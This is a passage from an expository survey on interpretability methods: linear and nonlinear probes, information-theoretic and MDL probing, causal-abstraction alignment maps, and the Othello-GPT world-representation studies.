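*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published online in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, predicts line breaks. Much of the text that a model learns from has lines of a fixed width, so to predict a break the model must keep track of how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe trained to predict this count after the first layer explained 98.5% of the variance, which misleadingly suggested that the model kept the count along a straight line.

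The model encodes the character count as a curve that twists through six dimensions. A method similar to a sparse autoencoder first found ten features that each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Because neighbouring ranges overlapped, Gurnee and colleagues suspected that each feature covered part of a continuous curve. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages.

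A linear probe can do so well on a curve because position along the curve can be read from a single direction, like height on a spiral staircase. A person's height can be used to work out exactly how far they have climbed, even though most of their movement is around the central column. Comparing many probes can reveal more than using just one. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 150 counts, six dimensions captured 82% of the variation among the probes' weights.

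Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional space. Erasing it from one early layer greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve also lets all the activations have similar lengths while keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish. If 150 counts lay at equal steps along a straight line, the largest would need an activation 150 times as long as the smallest, and the way transformers rescale activations would squeeze the large counts together.

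A curve also helps the model compare the current count with the width of the line. The model encodes the width on a second curve, and an attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the cosine between matching points from about 0.25 to nearly 1, and the head responds strongly when the line is almost full. If both numbers lay on straight lines, a linear step could only stretch or shift them, and their product would keep growing instead of peaking where they match. This is better evidence that a shape matters to a computation than researchers have for the weekday circle.

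Methods that list directions also obscure such shapes, even when they find all the parts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B typically split a manifold among many features, each active on a small stretch of it. The shape is visible only in the whole group, so the features will seem like unrelated detectors to someone who reads them one at a time.

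### Three features in a plane

Linear probes can also fail even when every feature has its own direction. Suppose a network stores three features, A, B and C, in a plane, with directions at 0, 45 and −45 degrees, and only one is active at a time. At strength 1, B gives the activation (0.71, 0.71) and C gives (0.71, −0.71). At strength 0.71, A gives (0.71, 0), which is halfway between them, so no linear probe can score it higher than both.

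Because A lies midway between B and C, a linear probe's reading for A is the average of its readings for B and C. If both of those are below the threshold, the reading for A must be too. So no linear probe can detect A at this strength without also responding to B or C.

A sparse decoder can separate the three features by using their known directions to search for the simplest combination that produces the activation. The activation (0.71, 0) could be 0.71 of A, or 0.5 of B plus 0.5 of C. The first combination uses one feature at strength 0.71, and the second uses two with a total strength of 1, so the decoder selects A.

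*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested linear probes on artificial activations built from known concepts. The probes had to detect whether a concept's strength exceeded 0.5. The test data consisted of combinations of concepts that were left out of the training data. For example, if concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in training, a probe may partly rely on concept 2 and then fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3.

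A sparse decoder given the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions from data, it was more accurate than linear probes with up to 500 concepts (92% versus 83%), but less accurate with more. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' directions and replaced the encoder with a sparse decoder, but this hardly helped because the directions were substantially wrong.

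The differences between methods are much smaller on real models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2, sparse decoding with learned directions averaged 95.8%, against 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These tasks did not involve new combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public language test that does. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of failure is common in a language model.

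This failure may be uncommon. If A usually occurs near full strength, a linear probe will usually be right, because A at strength 1 gives (1, 0), which is far from B and C. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of active features if a probe has to work on every allowed combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to the number of active features is enough if the probe only has to work with high probability. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that average accuracy can behave differently from worst-case accuracy.

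### Codes that use size instead of direction

The clearest failure of linear probes comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single list of numbers as their memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. They first guessed that the memory stored each position in its own set of directions, then that it stored each pair of neighbouring symbols this way, but neither guess held for the smallest networks.

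The networks control how much of each new symbol enters memory, and in the small networks this amount fell steadily through the sequence. This led Csordás and colleagues to a third guess, that the size of a symbol's vector encodes its position. They call this an *onion representation*, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

A memory that holds a single number can show the problem. Suppose each symbol is +1 or −1, and the memory holds the first symbol plus a tenth of the second.

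| First symbol | Second symbol | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| − | − | −1.1 |
| − | + | −0.9 |
| + | − | 0.9 |
| + | + | 1.1 |

A threshold at zero reads the first symbol. The second symbol alternates as the memory's value increases, so no single threshold can read it. But once the network has produced the first symbol, it can subtract that symbol's contribution from the memory. This leaves 0.1 or −0.1, and a threshold at zero then reads the second symbol.

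To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one symbol in the network's memory by subtracting its vector and adding another symbol's vector, with both scaled for the position. They compared this with swapping directions by counting how often each method made the network produce the intended sequence.

| Intervention | Size 48 (%) | Size 64 (%) | Size 128 (%) | Size 256 (%) | Size 512 (%) | Size 1,024 (%) |
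|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled vectors (onion) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion intervention worked. At size 64, linear probes could not recover the sequence, and neither could more flexible probes that tried to read all the positions at once. Probes that removed each symbol before reading the next succeeded. The onion intervention also worked in the largest networks, which do have separate directions for each position, so its success alone is weak evidence for an onion code. The case for an onion code in the small networks depends on the failure of the alternatives.

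A shortage of dimensions probably explains the difference. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to keep separate in 64 dimensions, while an onion code needs only 30 directions. Large language models also have far more to store than they have dimensions, so Csordás and colleagues think these models might use similar codes, but they did not test any transformers. An onion code suits only tasks where the model reads its memory in a fixed order.

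### Whether these encodings are linear

Lee and colleagues list the weekday circle, the number helix and the onion code as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Kantamneni and Tegmark present their helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. Braun calls it "almost certainly false" that all features are linear, universal, scalable and separate directions.

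A circular feature can still be linear in Olah's preferred sense, in which features add and scale. Each point on the circle lies on a ray from the centre, and moving along that ray changes the feature's strength but not its meaning. On this view, a probe for Monday finds a real direction, one of the many rays that make up the feature. The finding that uncertainty moves weekday activations inwards along a day's ray fits this view well.

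Engels and colleagues accept both uses of the word "linear". They can call their circles linear because each lies in a flat space of few dimensions, or nonlinear because that space has more than one dimension. Much of this dispute is therefore about terminology. If the seven days count as one feature, the circles refute the claim that every feature has one direction, but the results of Gupta and colleagues make it less certain that the days are one feature. The circles do not refute the claim that features add and scale.

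The onion code does contradict that claim, because shrinking a symbol's vector moves the symbol to a later position instead of making it weaker. Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for many questions about how to interpret a network's weights. So far the onion code has been found only in small recurrent networks trained on one task, so it is weak evidence that representations in language models are not linear in this sense.

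However, a linear probe can fail even when features add and scale. The features A, B and C meet both of Olah's conditions, but a linear probe cannot detect a weak A. Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function should be able to read a feature's strength with little noise, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. Including it would make linear probes a better test of linearity, but it would exclude features that a network could still store along directions and decode in several steps.

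None of these definitions requires that people can understand the feature. In the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith agreed that the linearity of features and their interpretability are separate hypotheses, since a network could store recognisable features in a more complicated format than directions. People can easily recognise the weekday circle once it is plotted, even though no single linear probe reveals it.

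## How powerful may a probe be before it finds anything?

A more flexible probe might find the circles, helices and onion codes that linear probes can miss, but a probe flexible enough to find any nonlinear encoding can also compute the property itself. For example, a linear probe on raw pixels almost never identifies the object in a picture, but a probe as large as the image classifier ResNet-50 could do so as well as ResNet-50 does. We would learn nothing from its success about what any layer had computed. This problem is pressing because some researchers now use entire language models as readouts.

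### Why every layer can hold the same information

Pimentel and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe cannot be too powerful. They treated probing as a way to estimate *mutual information*, which is how much an activation reduces uncertainty about a property. Uncertainty has a standard measure, entropy. If the property *T* takes each value *t* with probability *p*(*t*), its entropy is

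*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between *T* and an activation *R* is *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*), where *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about *T* that remains after observing *R*.

Nobody can calculate *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If the probe assigns probability *q* to the correct label, its loss is −log₂ *q*. Its average loss can never be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), and it gets closer as the probe's probabilities become more accurate. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however large it is. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it.

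The same definition leads to a result that undermines most probing. Let *S* be a sentence and *R* the activations a network computes from it.

1. The sentence determines the activations, so someone who knows *S* learns nothing more from *R*. This means that *H*(*T* | *S*) = *H*(*T* | *S*, *R*).
2. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so *H*(*T* | *S*, *R*) ≤ *H*(*T* | *R*). The activations therefore hold no more information about *T* than the sentence does. This is the *data-processing inequality*.
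3. If no two sentences produce the same activations, then the activations also determine the sentence. Steps 1 and 2 now work with *S* and *R* exchanged, so the sentence holds no more information than the activations do.

The two amounts must be equal. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights. A perfect probe would get the same score on the sentence itself as on any layer of a trained or untrained network.

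The assumption in step 3 is mild because activation space has far more points than there are sentences, so two sentences are very unlikely to share exactly the same point. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defends the assumption for language models and notes that an earlier proof covered only transformers with random weights.

Real probes can miss information that the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes to predict word classes in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText word vectors, which don't depend on the sentence. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they are at least as informative as its fastText vector. But in six of the languages, the estimated information was slightly lower for BERT. In Turkish, for example, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.23. With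 a limited number of examples, the BERT probe had not learned to extract all the available information.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers study how easily a probe can extract a property, but left the definition of "easily" to others. They warned that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

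### Information that a particular reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers one definition of usable information. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but is useless to anyone else.

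*Usable information* depends on a chosen family of readouts, each of which turns an activation into probabilities for the labels. It is the lowest average loss that any readout in the family can achieve without using the activation, minus the lowest that any can achieve using it. If the family contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions of a number, with a fixed margin of error, usable information is the amount of variance that a linear probe explains.

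In the two-bit example, the activation is (*a*, *b*), all four combinations are equally likely, and the property is XOR. XOR is true half the time, so the best readout that ignores the activation has a loss of 1 bit. The usual linear family computes a score *s* = *ua* + *vb* + *c* and assigns a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*) to XOR being true.

The margin *m* at each corner of the square is the score in favour of the correct answer, which is *s* where XOR is true and −*s* where it is false. The scores at the two true corners add up to *u* + *v* + 2*c*, and so do the scores at the two false corners, so the four margins always add up to zero. The loss at a corner is log₂(1 + *e*^−*m*). This curve bends upwards, so its average over several margins is never less than its value at the average margin. The average margin is zero, where the loss is 1 bit, so the average loss is at least 1 bit. No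 linear readout in this family can do better than ignoring the activation, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A linear probe can classify three of the four corners correctly and still have a higher average loss than guessing. Suppose its scores are 1 at both true corners and −1 at (0, 0). The score at (1, 1) must then be 3, which gives the wrong answer a probability of 95% and brings the average loss to 1.44 bits.

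A quadratic readout can use the score *k*(*a* + *b* − 2*ab* − ½), which is *k*/2 when XOR is true and −*k*/2 when it is false. With *k* = 20 the loss is less than 0.0001 bits, and it approaches zero as *k* grows. The usable information for quadratic readouts is therefore 1 bit.

| Activation | Mutual information with XOR (bits) | Usable by linear readouts (bits) | Usable by quadratic readouts (bits) |
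|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (*a*, *b*, *ab*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron that computes *ab* adds no mutual information, but it makes one more bit of information usable by a linear readout. Xu and colleagues point out that usable information can increase as a network processes its input, whereas mutual information cannot. This fits the finding that later layers are easier to probe.

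The result depends on the exact family, though. Some readouts that are also linear in an ordinary sense apply a threshold to the score and then give one fixed probability on each side. Such a readout can separate (0, 0) from the other three corners, which leaves an average loss of 0.69 bits, so the usable information is now 0.31 bits.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which still uses the measure, calls it an "observer-relative" version of mutual information. Researchers must specify an observer to apply the definition, but the choice of observer is left to them. Linear readouts are a natural choice for studying what the next layer can read in one step. Researchers who want to know whether activations could leak private information should choose the most powerful readouts available.

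### Counting the cost of the probe

Another approach is to allow powerful probes but count the bits needed to describe them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can compress them using a trained probe's predictions, so that the number of bits needed for the labels equals the probe's total loss. Bob does not have the probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

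Voita and Titov measured this description length in two ways. In the first, Alice sends the probe's weights, with less precision for weights that matter less. In the second, called online coding, she never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next batch, and they both retrain on all the labels sent so far. They repeat this, with each batch roughly doubling the total sent, until Bob has all the labels. The message is short if the probe learns from few examples.

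They tried this on the grammatical tags and the random control tags that Hewitt and Liang had used with ELMo. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, large enough to memorise easily. The uncompressed labels would take about 5,100 kilobits. The message lengths below are for online coding.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Message, real tags (kilobits) | Message, random tags (kilobits) |
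|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones. But the random tags took many more bits, because a probe has to learn them word by word, while it can learn a general rule for many of the real ones. The two upper layers gave almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the second layer needed 20% more bits. Sending the probe's weights instead gave the same rankings. Voita and Titov also found that message lengths stayed stable across ten probe sizes and designs, while accuracies did not.

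This comparison is better than one based on accuracy alone, and it removes the need to choose a single probe size in advance. But it doesn't set a threshold for how short a message must be before a layer counts as encoding a property. Even the message for the random tags shrank to a tenth of its original length when the probe used ELMo's first layer, although nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to encode those tags.

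### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions do not avoid the problem, even though they test how the network behaves when its activations change.

Researchers often train an *alignment map* to find which part of an activation to swap in an interchange intervention. The map is a reversible function that translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variables of the proposed algorithm. Researchers apply the map to the activations from two runs, swap the coordinates for one variable, reverse the map and let the first run continue. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear, and a linear map could miss a variable encoded nonlinearly.

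Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, a suitable map exists for every algorithm that solves the network's task. They make five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** someone could list all the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- **No collisions:** no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
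- **Enough room:** the network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two steps. The map first gives a code to every activation that occurs in a normal run, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. Since no two inputs produce the same activation, any one coordinate also identifies the input. In the example of the network that adds three numbers, one coordinate is therefore enough to work out *a* + *b*, which the network was proposed to compute before adding *c*, as well as *b* + *c* or any other function of the input.

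The second step deals with swaps. If a researcher takes the coordinate for *a* + *b* from a run on (7, 5, 4) and the rest from a run on (1, 2, 3), the serial numbers no longer match. No normal run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into almost any activation. The proposed algorithm would output 12 + 3 = 15, so the map translates the mixture into an activation that makes the network output 15. Another map can support the rival proposal that the network computes *b* + *c* first, by translating its own mixture into an activation that makes the network output 1 + 9 = 10. Both maps pass every test, even though the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer and the map computes the rest of the algorithm.

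### Random language models that pass the test

The theorem proves that such a map exists but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps on Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

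With nonlinear maps, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of interventions, at all four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. None of these untrained models can do the task, and only the two larger ones could do it after training.

A smaller experiment had a known right answer. Two algorithms can solve the same logic problem, because "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" is equivalent to "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. Linear maps matched the first network to the right algorithm perfectly and to the wrong one about 75% of the time. For the second network, the figures were 100% and about 65%. Nonlinear maps matched the first network almost perfectly to both algorithms, and they could not distinguish the algorithms in the second network either. However, the training had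 placed the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map could easily find them, so the experiment does not show that linear maps would identify the right algorithm in a network that had developed its own encoding.

The complexity of the map a network needs is more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers scored close to 100% from the start of training to the end. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. Training evidently makes the variable easier to extract. Similarly, Voita and Titov found that some layers allow a shorter description of the tags.

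Testing on new material also helps. In the main experiment, the same names could appear in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that were not in the training sentences, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the maps for the random model had learned about particular names, while the trained model had an encoding that also worked for new ones.

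The paper's title refers to the choice researchers now face between allowing only linear maps, which may miss nonlinear encodings, and allowing any map, which makes a perfect score uninformative. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise some balance between a map's accuracy and its complexity, though they say they have no principled way to set that balance. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the accuracy of linear maps tracked the model's own performance, but they could not formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may do part of the task.

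For now, a researcher who uses a nonlinear map should at least test it on new material and, as with a probe, on an untrained copy of the network.

### Probes that do not depend on the choice of coordinates

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) looked for a principle for deciding which probes to allow. Two networks can give identical scores to every possible output for every input, yet have activations that differ, for example by a rotation or a stretch. They argue that a claim about what a network represents should not depend on such differences, so a family of probes that can read a property from one network's activations should also be able to read it from the other's.

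They proved exactly how much the activations can differ at the last layer. The first network computes its scores as *Uh*, where *h* is its last activation and *U* is a matrix of weights, and the second computes them as *U*′*h*′. The scores are identical, so *U*′*h*′ = *Uh* for every input. If every direction in *h*′ affects some score, some matrix *P* undoes *U*′, and multiplying both sides by *P* gives *h*′ = *PUh*. The same matrix *PU* therefore converts the first network's activation into the second's for every input. The conversion is reversible if the first network's activations also span their whole space and every direction in that space affects some score. If the last layer also adds constants to the scores, the activations can differ by a shift as well, so they are related by an *affine map*, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector.

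They then asked which families of probes are stable under every reversible affine map. They also wanted the families to be small, so that a probe could not learn the whole task. They defined a small family as one in which every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. They proved that the only such families are the polynomials up to some degree, apart from the trivial family that always outputs zero. Linear probes have degree 1, and quadratic probes, which also use squares and products of pairs of entries, have degree 2.

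A few examples suggest why other functions fail. Doubling the input of *x*² gives 4*x*², the same function with a new weight. Multiplying the input of *e*^*x* by 2, 3 and so on gives *e*^(2*x*), *e*^(3*x*) and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so weighted sums of a finite list can't produce them all. A ReLU has the same problem, because each shift puts its bend in a new place. The polynomial list must also be complete. A probe that can use *x*, *y* and *xy* but not *y*² is unstable, because replacing *x* with *x* + *y* turns *xy* into *xy* + *y*².

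The theorem gives a reason to use linear probes beyond convenience, but that reason depends largely on the definition of "small". A probe with ten hidden neurons is also stable under affine maps, because its first set of weights can compensate for the change of coordinates. The theorem excludes it only because adding two such probes can require twenty hidden neurons, so no finite list generates the whole family. Someone who measured a probe's size by its number of weights could accept neural probes as well.

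### What a quadratic probe adds

A full quadratic probe is usually too large to be practical. For an activation with 4,096 entries it has about 8.4 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor therefore used a smaller kind, which multiplies two linear readouts and adds a third:

(*v* · *h* + *b*)(*w* · *h* + *c*) + (*u* · *h* + *d*)

An affine change of coordinates turns any probe of this kind into another of the same kind. One product is also enough to compute the XOR of two bits *a* and *b*, which equals ½ − 2(*a* − ½)(*b* − ½). With two bits hidden in a 64-dimensional space, a linear probe for whether they matched scored 50.1%, about chance, while a full quadratic probe scored 100%.

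Their test on language models concerned whether a subject and a verb agree in number, as "dogs" and "run" do. The two words agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement has the same form as the two-bit problem. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to both words, and trained a second readout on the 60 resulting scores. The results below give the probability that the readout ranks an agreeing pair above a non-agreeing one, so guessing would score 0.5.

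| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million parameters | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million parameters | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The readout with one product beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. The full quadratic readout did worse than the one-product readout because it overfitted, scoring at least 0.995 on its training data.

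However, the gain does not show that Pythia represents agreement. To prevent the readouts from recognising sentences, Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of every pair from different sentences. Pythia never processed the two words together, so it could not have computed whether they agreed. It supplied the grammatical number of each word, and the readout compared them. This is a milder and more visible case of the old problem that a powerful probe can compute a property the model does not represent.

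Limiting a probe's power matters less for people who only want to monitor a model. Lee and Kondor also trained readouts to detect when a chatbot had either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. This is an XOR of two properties, whether the request is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The one-product readout scored 0.976 and the linear one 0.906. A developer can use the better detector whether or not the chatbot itself combines the two properties.

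### The degree and the earlier layers

The theorem does not determine which degree to choose. Polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 10 are all stable under affine maps, and a high enough degree can fit any finite set of examples. A researcher needs some other reason to limit the degree, and the network's design may provide one. A neuron begins with a weighted sum, which has degree 1. An attention head computes how much one token attends to another by adding up products of linear readouts from the two tokens, which has degree 2. A probe that multiplies readouts from two tokens is therefore close to something a later attention head could compute in one step, whereas no component of a standard transformer computes a polynomial of degree 10 in this way.

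The proof also covers only the last layer, because it relies on the formula that turns activations into scores. Lee and Kondor leave the question open for earlier layers and suggest that other symmetries, perhaps only approximate ones, may hold there. Two networks with identical outputs can differ by more than an affine map in their middle layers. One might store *a* and *b* at some layer and compute their XOR later, while the other already stores *a* and the XOR at that layer. A linear probe would find the XOR in the second network and miss it in the first. Such a difference would count against the probe at the last layer, but at a middle layer it may be what the researcher wants to know, since one network has already done a step of the computation that the other has yet to do.

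## How does the choice of concept decide whether an encoding is linear?

A linear probe needs labels, which researchers usually take from their own concepts. A probe that fails with one set of labels can succeed with another on the same activations. The best-known example comes from a network that learned the board game Othello.

### Black and white discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out the board from a list of moves therefore takes some calculation.

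In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, and the network had to predict a legal next move without being given the rules or shown a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The rate was 0.02% for a version trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

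Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer of the model, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained copy of the model. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer, while its error on the untrained copy never fell below 25%. They concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

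The network also used this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves that were legal on the altered board.

### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that the network stored simpler features linearly and that the probe was calculating the colours from them, even though the successful interventions seemed to be evidence for a nonlinear encoding. One neuron responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. This makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both, so tracking ownership lets it reuse one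 set of calculations.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared probes for the two sets of labels.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, earliest activations (%) | Accuracy, best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

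The linear probe for ownership did better than the nonlinear probe for colour because colour is the XOR of ownership and turn. A disc is white if exactly one of "this disc is mine" and "it is black's turn" is true.

| Player to move | "Mine" | "Yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | white |
| White | white | black |

If the activation stores ownership along one direction, a high reading means black on black's turns and white on white's, so it does not predict colour over a whole game. Colour is the XOR of ownership and turn, so even if the activation also has a direction for the turn, a linear probe cannot compute colour from the two, as in the example of the two bits, though a probe with a hidden layer can.

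The linear probes learned little about colour, even though they were 75% accurate. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

Nanda also trained linear probes only on odd moves or only on even moves. These were nearly perfect, and they worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once their output was reversed.

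Marks found that linear probes could read nearly every XOR of two properties in LLaMA-2. Othello-GPT is a counterexample because it encodes ownership linearly but not the XOR of ownership and turn.

### What the interventions could not decide

Nanda and colleagues changed discs in the network's representation of the board by adding the linear probe's directions to the activations. The network's list of legal moves then had an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' nonlinear method and 2.72 with no intervention.

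Both methods worked because they made the same change. On any one move the turn is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white also changes who owns it. The interventions therefore show that the network uses its encoding of the board, but not whether that encoding represents colour or ownership.

Comparing different moves separates the two, because the direction for "mine" keeps its meaning throughout the game, while a direction for "black" would have to be reversed after every move. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is consistent with a network that represents ownership. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that intervening with linear directions at certain layers also changed the predicted moves. It suggests that the network develops and uses its representation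 of the board about halfway through its layers.

### Linear all along, or rescued by a new label

On one reading, the encoding was linear all along and the first researchers had probed for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Before learning of Nanda's result, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing a calculation on top of a linear encoding. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected the encoding itself to be nonlinear.

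A sceptic can reply that the linear representation hypothesis was bound to find support. Whenever a linear probe fails for one property, a defender of the hypothesis can look for another that is linearly decodable, and one always exists. For any fixed vector *w*, the property "*w* · *h* is greater than zero" is by definition linearly decodable from the activation *h*, even in a network with random weights.

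The new labels for Othello-GPT used ownership, a concept people already understood. Ownership also explained observations that had nothing to do with fitting the probe, such as the alternating neuron and the specialised attention heads. A property defined only by the probe's output would have explained none of them. Still, a successful linear probe is weak evidence for the general hypothesis if researchers were free to keep changing the property until one worked.

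The concept is harder to choose in an example from Nanda and colleagues, in which a hypothetical network calculates the gravitational force between two objects and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. We could say that the network encodes distance nonlinearly, or that it encodes squared distance linearly. Newton's law uses the square, so squared distance may be the more natural quantity for the network, but Nanda and colleagues conclude that a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

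The two descriptions may also be hard to tell apart with a probe. If the distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe on this neuron would explain 94% of the variance in distance and 100% of the variance in squared distance. A researcher who saw only the first result could reasonably report that the network encodes distance linearly.

### Naming the model, layer, feature and dataset

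Lee and colleagues propose that every claim about linear representation should name four things: a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The researcher also has to choose a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature *f* is then linearly represented at that location if some weights *W* and constants *b* satisfy

average over the dataset of error(*Wh* + *b*, *f*) ≤ ε

where *h* is the activation for each input. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which needs an intervention.

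Under this definition, the Othello results no longer conflict. In the middle layers of Othello-GPT, with an error tolerance of 5%, ownership is linearly represented over whole games and colour is not. If the dataset contains only odd moves, colour is linearly represented too. If the tolerance is raised to 30%, colour is linearly represented even over whole games, mostly because the probe can detect empty squares.

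The definition also makes it possible to tell apart different features that share a name. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of "gender" tested whether a model's representation of "king" could be turned into that of "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding that the first feature is encoded linearly would not show that the second is too.

This makes each claim refutable but narrow. A result for one feature in one model may not hold for another feature or a later model. The definition also doesn't specify which feature to test. A researcher could try twenty descriptions of the board and report only the one that worked, so researchers should choose the feature before the final test and report the failures.

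Olah's prediction was too vague to test because Olah did not specify which linear features lay underneath. But the same general expectation led Nanda to look for them, so the broad hypothesis can still guide research.

### Green and grue

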